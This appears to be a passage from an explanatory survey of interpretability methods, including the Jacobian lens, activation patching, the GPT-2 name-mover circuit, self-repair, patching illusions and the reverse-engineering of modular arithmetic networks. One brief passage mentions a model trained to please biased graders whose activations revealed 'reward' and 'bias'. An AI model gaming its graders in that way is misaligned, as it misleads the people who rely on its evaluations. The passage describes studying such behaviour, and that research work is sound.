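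Reconstruction carries some information about whether a description's claims are true. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often right than isolated ones. All these checks used claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. It is uncertain whether the same rules of thumb apply to claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which people most want to verify.

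A verbalizer is an entire language model, so it can infer things that the activation does not contain. An SAE is less able to do this because its encoder is one matrix multiplication followed by a cutoff. A verbalizer is also slow. It writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

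It takes less compute to describe an activation by the words it tends to make the model produce. The logit lens, the oldest method of this kind, takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the final step that normally turns the last layer's vector into token scores. It works poorly in early layers, probably because they do not yet represent information in the form this step requires.

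*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when a researcher slightly changes each number at layer ℓ. The method calculates these slopes for the same position and all later ones, over 1,000 prompts, and averages them into one matrix, J. To read an activation h, it computes

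scores = W_U · norm(J h)

where norm rescales the vector and W_U is the model's own final matrix. Replacing J with a matrix that changes nothing gives back the logit lens. Once someone has calculated J for a layer, each reading takes only a couple of matrix multiplications.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it only counted. As the count progressed, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. It also showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". On a model trained to please biased graders, much like the one in the auditing exercise, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". Anthropic invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, one of which includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an openly available model.

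The averaging makes the lens general but discards context. If a direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one kind of text, raises it by 1 in another and lowers it by 1 in a third, the lens gives an increase of 1 for all three. It therefore shows what an activation tends to make the model output, which may differ from its effect in a particular sentence. The basic lens can also identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

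Later versions remove some of the noise. The R-lens calculates the slopes by a different rule, which improves the readings in early layers. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in October 2026, includes that change and also sorts the activations at each layer into clusters. It calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the clusters with poor readings. In the researchers' tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it takes no more compute to use than the earlier lenses and still averages over contexts.

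Refinements of this kind will not reveal computation that the model cannot put into words. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the part of the activations that the lens reads, the model had trouble with complex reasoning but still wrote fluently, understood its input and drew many routine inferences. Most of the model's features lay outside that part.

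## Changing activations and watching the result

The simplest way to test whether a network uses a component's output is ablation, in which a researcher replaces that output partway through a run and lets every later layer recompute. Setting the output to zero can remove too much, because later components may rely on its usual value as a constant. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, which removes only what varies between them. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different prompt.

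Activation patching uses a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt (the clean run) and save the activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt (the corrupted run) and record the output.
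3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved in step 1.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries something that helps the model tell the two landmarks apart. To measure how far it moves, subtract the model's score for "Rome" from its score for "Paris" in each run and compute

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

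Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The recovery is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8, so patching this one activation closed 80% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the difference to its clean value. The recoveries of different components need not add up to 1.

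### A circuit for choosing between two names

The best-known result of these methods comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which tried to work out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". A person could find it by listing the names and crossing out the one that appears twice. The model, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The average margin was 3.56 logits, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

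For their corrupted prompts, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence patterns but used three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They then worked backwards from the output, starting with the heads that affect the final scores directly rather than through other heads. Ordinary patching cannot isolate these direct effects, because changing a head affects everything after it. They therefore developed path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen connections.

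Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raised the margin. They attended strongly to "Mary", and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its score. Wang and colleagues, who called these name mover heads, also applied the heads' weights to the vectors of many names to see what each head would write if it attended fully to one of those names. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

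The next question was why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Patching the paths into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Without the normal output of these heads, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". The four heads carry two signals, the repeated name itself and the position where it first appeared, and the position matters more. But they attend to the second "John", so they must get the first one's position from earlier heads, which another round of patching found.

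| Type of head | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copies information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", finds the first and records where it was |
| Induction | 4 | Does the same by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Passes this to the end of the sentence and turns the name movers away from "John" |
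| Name mover | 3 | Copies the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copies names when the name movers are switched off |

This account is much closer to the engineer's account of the 6502 chip than anything Jonas and Kording recovered, because it says what each part does and in what order. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the margin was still 3.10, 87% of the original.

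The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" added in the middle, GPT-2 rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

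### What the circuit leaves out

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers, expecting the model to fail, but the margin fell by only 5% because other heads were now copying the name.

After this they no longer trusted the 87% by itself, and added a test of completeness. If the circuit includes every head that matters, removing some of its heads should have the same effect on the isolated circuit as on the whole model. This held when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the two margins differed by as much as 3.09, almost the entire original margin. Those sets mixed several types of head and made no obvious sense. Judged by faithfulness alone, a smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads would have looked better, because it came within 0.1 of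 the whole model's margin while the full circuit was off by 0.46.

The account also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in all the experiments described so far. Removing any single MLP other than the first made little difference, but the model could not do the task when all the MLPs except the first were removed.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, re-examined the circuit. Replacing the outputs of its 26 heads with outputs from corrupted prompts lowered the margin by 4.75, but doing this to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is working, but lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, when the circuit is not.

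The name "backup" is also partly wrong. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and three of those four seem to contribute all along, since their effect is about the same whether or not the name movers are running. Others fit the name. One head's contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed, and another goes from hurting the answer to helping it.

### Later components compensate for a missing one

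Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it also occurs in models other than GPT-2 and on prompts other than sentences about Mary and John. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's score with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far the score falls when the researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

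The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In most layers it was smaller. After an ablation, a later attention layer often began to contribute more, and late MLPs, which had been lowering the score of the model's top answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of what the ablation had removed. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so something else must be able to cause self-repair.

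*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair when single heads were ablated on ordinary text, in several families of models. In the paper's worked example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. A researcher with only the ablation result would credit the head with 40% of its direct contribution in the intact model.

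Removing a head can lower a token's score by less than the head added, even if no other part takes over its function. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Without the head, the MLP subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 0.3 rather than 1.

Part of the repair comes from the model rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before the final step. Removing a head usually makes the stream a little smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. If a token's score is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it, removing the head leaves 14.5. A 2% enlargement raises that to 14.79, so the measured loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

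Compensation for the same head varies enormously from one token to the next, so researchers can't correct for it as they could if it were a steady 60%. Sometimes it exceeds the head's original contribution, so removing the head improves the prediction. Rushing and Nanda point out that this makes a head's true effect unclear. The problem does limited damage to the search for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. But components near the cutoff could easily be wrongly included or excluded.

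Researchers still don't agree on why self-repair happens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that it is done. The backup name movers do move names in other kinds of text, but previous token heads don't seem to have substitutes. Some self-repair may just happen because the experimenter has put the network into a state that training never prepared it for.

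### The result depends on the comparison

Patching can run in either direction. A researcher can restore one clean activation in a corrupted run, as in the Eiffel Tower example, or put one corrupted activation into a clean run. The first is sometimes called denoising and the second noising, and they measure different things. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, restoring one recovers that answer, while corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting one is enough to make the answer wrong.

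Both patterns occur in the name circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring name mover 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero) raised the margin by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting it in a clean run lowered the margin by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. The heads that detect the repeated name showed the reverse pattern. Restoring one of them alone has almost no effect, because the corrupted sentence has no repeated name to detect. Noising ranked all nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads in its top 26, but denoising ranked only one of them that high. Noising is the usual choice, so most published rankings place parts that have substitutes too low.

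The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. When the two names trade places, the two methods rank GPT-2 small's heads in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation falls to 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it is 0.15. An induction head that ranks second by noising with unrelated names drops out of the top 26 when the names trade places, because the sentence still contains a repeated name. The disagreement mostly disappears in networks compiled from Tracr programs, so tests on those networks won't reveal it.

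The recovery also depends on what is measured. In the example with 3, −2 and 2, it was 0.8. For the same three runs, the probability of "Paris" when the only alternative is "Rome" is 95% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run and 88% in the patched run, which gives a recovery of 0.91. Counting only which city wins gives 1. The choice of measure matters in the name task too. The figure of 99.3% comes from comparing the two names with each other, but the average probability of the right name was 49%, since the sentence could also go on with "the" or "his". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at about 80%. The circuit explains why the model ranks Mary above John, but it explains much less about why the model produces a name at all.

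### Finding a fact and changing it

One practical test of whether patching finds the right place is to make a change there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) did this with facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. To locate a fact, the researchers used a form of patching called causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject, such as "The Space Needle", until the model no longer gave the right answer. In one example, this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. They then restored the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time and calculated the recovery score from the probabilities.

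To change a fact, they used ROME, an editing method that rewrites one MLP's weights so that the model gives a new, false answer. ROME's designers chose the layer to edit partly because its average causal tracing score was high. One would therefore expect an edit to work best when that layer holds the fact being changed.

Across 652 facts, tracing results barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between the recovery score and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Results were similar for other editing methods. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation within any one layer for tracing to predict. But if edits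 succeed at almost every layer, it is hard to treat a successful edit as proof of where a fact is stored.

Causal tracing finds places where restoring information is enough to bring the answer back, whereas editing requires a place where new information will override whatever the rest of the model contributes. Hase and colleagues made editing more like tracing with a task that also starts from a noisy subject and aims for the true answer. On this task, tracing results did correlate with editing success, but always choosing an early or middle layer would still have worked better than using tracing to choose one.

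### States the network never enters by itself

So far the experimenter has replaced the whole output of a component. If features are directions in activation space, it makes more sense to replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Let a be the activation in one run, b the activation in another, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

b + (v·a − v·b)v

which has a's value along v and b's values everywhere else.

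Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. The researcher starts with a guess about the algorithm, such as that the model stores which of two names came first. For a pair of prompts, the guess implies what the model should answer if that one variable took its value from the other prompt. Training then adjusts v, but not the model's weights, so that patching along v produces that answer as often as possible. The researcher tests v on new pairs. The share of answers that match the guess is called the interchange intervention accuracy, and a high value is supposed to show that the model stores the variable along v. The standard version allows only linear changes of coordinates. This restriction matters because a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

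Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch along v can work perfectly even though the network does not use v. Their toy network has three neurons and copies its input x to its output. Neurons 1 and 3 both hold x, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so neuron 1 has no effect on the output. The activations are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5.

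We now patch from the second run into the first, along the direction halfway between neuron 1 and neuron 2. The formula adds 2 to both neurons and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as we would expect if the network stored x along that direction. But neuron 1 is disconnected from the output, and neuron 2 is never active on any real input. The patch works because the difference in neuron 1 between the two runs leads it to change neuron 2, which affects the output.

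Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes little to the name task by Wang and colleagues' account. DAS found a direction there that seemed to encode the order of the names. They also connected the effect to editing, since changing an MLP's weights in the way ROME does can be roughly equivalent to patching along one direction. An edit may therefore succeed by activating a previously unused pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which would help explain Hase and colleagues' results. In the residual stream, however, DAS found a direction for name order that held up in further experiments.

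In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, objected to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues' test takes a direction, discards the part that the next weights map to zero, and checks whether patching along the remainder still works. Wu and colleagues applied this test to neuron 3 in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejects neuron 3.

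Wu and colleagues also disputed the evidence from GPT-2. In the MLP layers, changing activations along the supposedly illusory directions produced the expected answer in only 0% to 4.2% of cases, while the model itself got 91.6% of the task right. They consider this a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the margin between the names shifted, and that shift can be large without changing the answer. More generally, Wu and colleagues regard these directions as facts about how the network's representations are arranged, not as illusions.

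The reply shows that the test is unreliable and that the evidence from GPT-2 was weaker than it first appeared. But a successful patch still isn't enough to infer how the network normally works. Neuron 2 is zero on every input the toy network can receive, so a patch that works through it shows a way to control the network, but not how the network copies x.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that an intervention often creates an activation unlike any that occurs naturally. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues tested for this divergence in three common methods, including DAS and reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, and found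 it in all three.

Some departures from natural activations are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others switch on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs of that kind never activate. Grant and colleagues built a small example with three hidden units, in which a total above zero means class A. To turn a B into an A, they added the average A activations minus the average B activations, which is a common way of patching.

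| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the first does so through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input, while the second works through unit 1, as a real A would. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both as successes. In an extended version of the example, the same patch gives the expected answer in some contexts and a third, wrong answer in others, so a test in one context can miss the problem.

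As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values of the variables. In a language model with 7 billion weights, this reduced departures from natural activations without lowering the accuracy. The term reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, and they had no general way of telling them apart.

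### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

To study the harmful kind, researchers need cases where they know an intervention has used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting the pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

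Each planted unit becomes active only if the value along a particular direction in the input to a later MLP exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set this threshold slightly higher than the largest value on any of their prompts, so the planted units stay inactive on all the prompts and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes the model into an unusual state can activate them. Liu and Chen could then rerun the intervention with the planted units switched off. If a successful intervention no longer gave the expected answer, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

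The pathways came in four kinds. The first used new units that changed the answer directly, the second acted through a single existing neuron, and the third spread the same push over 64 existing neurons. The fourth and hardest kind spread the push over 128 neurons, and Liu and Chen limited each one to values it takes on ordinary prompts, so only the combination of values was unnatural. In all, they ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, patches along average differences and several versions of DAS.

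Measuring how far a patched activation is from natural ones failed to catch bad interventions in Liu and Chen's tests. They scored each detector by AUROC, here the chance that it ranks a success through the wrong mechanism above a genuine one. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Successes through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen think this is because a small change to the activation can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. On the verb task, the same measure never scored above 0.62.

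Their own test looks at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of values it takes on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They repeat the intervention while clamping each neuron to its range, which means moving any value outside the range back to the nearest limit. Then they calculate

dependence = (margin − clamped margin) / typical natural margin

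counting a negative result as zero. If the margin is 4 after the patch and 1 with the clamps on, and a typical natural margin is 3, the dependence is 1. Activity outside the natural range then accounts for as much of the decision as a typical prompt's whole margin.

On the first three kinds of pathway, this test scored 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check because they designed the test to detect neurons outside their normal ranges. The fourth kind has no such neurons, and the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A modified test first moves each layer's activations towards similar natural ones, so that it can respond to unusual combinations. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task. On the pronoun task, it scored 0.48 for Qwen and 0.57 for GPT-2, which is little or no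 better than guessing.

DAS was especially likely to find the planted pathways, because its training selects whichever direction changes the answer most easily. On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained on a model containing one of the first three kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through the planted units. On the verb task, the share was below 10% in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, but up to 76% in Qwen. In all these cases, a high interchange intervention accuracy would have looked like good evidence. Penalising DAS for causing unusual activity in later layers cut the share on GPT-2's pronoun task from nearly all to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen have not tried the penalty on the larger models.

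Planted pathways can't show how often natural ones exist, so Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the original models, adding a third task, the one about Mary and John. For the ordinary interventions, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task had a dependence above 1. They then barred DAS from using the direction it had found before or the strongest directions of variation in the activations, because any success under those limits might come from a hidden pathway. With only one of the strongest directions excluded, the restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of those successes had a dependence above 1. The model's real signal probably extends over more directions than were excluded, much as Wu and colleagues had argued.

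Qwen was the exception. On the verb task, 49 of restricted DAS's 154 successes had a dependence above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the pronoun task. All of them came from patches at the last token, which pushed neurons that are active on ordinary prompts beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because this model has no planted pathway that could be switched off to check them. Self-repair also complicates the clamping test, because later components may respond to the clamps and distort the measured loss.

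The results for GPT-2 and Pythia are also less reassuring because the test can miss some hidden pathways. In models with planted pathways, a dependence above 1 caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds, but never more than 2.6% for the fourth. Ordinary patches could therefore rely quite often on unnatural combinations of normal-looking neurons without being detected. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last position in the text, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention heads.

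## Attempts to reverse-engineer a whole computation

Patching and ablation test claims about one part of a network at a time. Several research groups have tried to explain every step of a trained network's computation from input to output, as an engineer can for a chip. They began with one-layer networks that do a single kind of arithmetic, because a person can check every possible input to them.

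### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Sums modulo 113 start again from 0 after 112, much as hours start again after 12. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. The network soon memorised those but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on unseen questions climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. By the end, the weights had to contain something more general than a list of answers.

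The recorded activations rose and fell in regular waves as either input number increased. Nanda and colleagues therefore applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the network's weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies contributed substantially to the vectors for the input numbers, and later parts of the network used five of those six.

Each frequency is a way of arranging the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores its position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the attention heads and the MLP do with a pair of identities from school trigonometry:

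cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The final matrices score every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 at (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, and the second gives 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) is where the number 1 sits. The candidates then get these scores:

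| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With seven numbers on the circle, the right answer beats the best wrong answer by 0.38 using one frequency and by 1.60 using two. With 113 numbers, the best wrong answer at any single frequency would score 0.9985, compared with 1 for the right answer, so adding up five frequencies helps.

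Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and using it instead of the real scores cut the loss by about 80%, so the missing 5% was evidently noise. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores did serious damage, and removing any other did none. If the account is right, the output should depend on only ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Deleting those ten raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

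The account also explained the grokking. The researchers could measure, at each stage of training, how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The rotation circuit began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on unseen questions improved. That improvement came when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers. Nobody could have seen this from the test scores, but the researchers still could not predict when the improvement would come.

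### The same circle, a different algorithm

Two networks can both arrange numbers in such circles but add them differently, so finding the circles isn't enough to identify the method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza* by training two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every position the same fixed weight. Both arranged the numbers in circles. The first used roughly the method just described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The second used a method they call the Pizza, which averages the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

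On a 12-hour dial, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4. The direction of the midpoint therefore gives away the sum. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so the score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is a weakness because every pair of opposite numbers on the dial has the same midpoint, the centre, even when their sums differ. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8. The network compensates by using several circles, each with different pairs opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, and the Clock network got 100%.

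"The Clock and the Pizza" also used the extra factor to tell the two algorithms apart. When only one circle of the Pizza network was kept at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for 75%. A researcher who had only thought of the Clock might have taken 75% as good evidence for it.

Besides its three main circles, the Pizza network also contained three that it hardly used, though a probe would have found all six. On their own, the extra three gave the right answer 16.7% of the time, while the main three gave it 99.7% of the time.

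Small changes to the network's width or attention strength switched it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks used neither. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single, more abstract description that would cover all these circuits. Without one, researchers who find that a trained network adds with a Clock still have to check whether the next network does too.

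Researchers at first saw no structure in networks trained to multiply modulo a prime. The Fourier transform showed every frequency in use, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the earlier analyses had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, one can multiply them by adding the exponents, 2 + 4 = 6, which counts as 0 because the cycle has six steps. The answer is 3⁰ = 1, which matches 2 × 4 = 8 modulo 7. With the numbers sorted by exponent, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clear groups. The network multiplies by adding exponents in this way. Researchers could inspect every weight from the start, but they saw the pattern only after choosing the right mathematics for the analysis.

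### Two complete accounts of one network

A harder task, combining shuffles of five cards, led to an open dispute. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always gives the same result as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and must name the single shuffle equivalent to b followed by a. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes a version in which training covers 40% of the 14,400 pairs. The remaining pairs combine the same shuffles in new ways, so the network can get them right only by learning the rule.

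*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained a network with one hidden layer by generalising the rotation algorithm. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle as a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them in the hidden layer. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is largest for the right candidate.

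The evidence resembled the evidence for addition. The scores of two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output. The vectors for the shuffles used only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, exactly as many as those matrices need. Deleting the part of the hidden layer that held the product of the main matrices raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, while deleting the rest had no effect. Chughtai and colleagues described the algorithm as completely reverse-engineered.

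In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task. They also claimed to have completely reverse-engineered it, but they described a different algorithm. They noticed that before ReLU, each neuron's input from a or b took only a few distinct values. Every shuffle in a particular family, called a coset, produced the same value.

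One neuron helps to check whether the combined shuffle moves the fifth card to the first position. Shuffle b moves the fifth card to some position, and shuffle a then moves the card at some position to the front. The fifth card ends up first if these two positions are the same.

| Place | Input if a brings this card to the front | Input if b moves the fifth card here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
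| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The neuron adds the two inputs, which cancel only when the places match, so an active neuron means "the fifth card does not end up first". ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect the other mismatches. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of card and place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

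Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. As expected from the table, reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to 0%, and reversing both left it at 100%. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −2 into 2 instead of 0. Although no network had been trained with the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell from about two millionths to less than one trillionth, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. They found no sign that the hidden layer multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of matrices with a single entry.

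### Why full access did not settle it

The two groups disagreed even though both had every weight and could run every possible input. Much of the difficulty was that their accounts give nearly the same scores. For the set of matrices the network relied on most, the sum of the diagonal is one less than the number of cards that the candidate and the true answer put in the same place. Stander and colleagues' network counts the places where the two agree. A correlation with the output can't distinguish the two accounts, and both groups' ablations removed much the same weights.

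In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both earlier teams had described the individual neurons correctly but that neither had worked out how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had left the step where ReLU multiplies the matrices as a black box. Stander and colleagues had not explained how the network sets its values for the cosets, and many values that fit their description would work badly.

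The missing explanation is geometric. Shuffling four cards corresponds to turning or reflecting a pyramid with four identical faces, so that the four arrows from its centre to its corners swap places. With five cards there are five arrows, evenly spread in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of arrows. It measures where a sends one of them and where b sends the other, along a direction that all the neurons in the circuit share. An arrow can only land where one of the five arrows already points, so each measurement has only five possible values, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, which explains the cosets. The turns and reflections are the matrices of Chughtai and colleagues, though no neuron has to multiply two of them.

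This account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The first set has five arrows and needs 25 neurons, one for each pair of arrows, while the second has ten arrows and needs 100.

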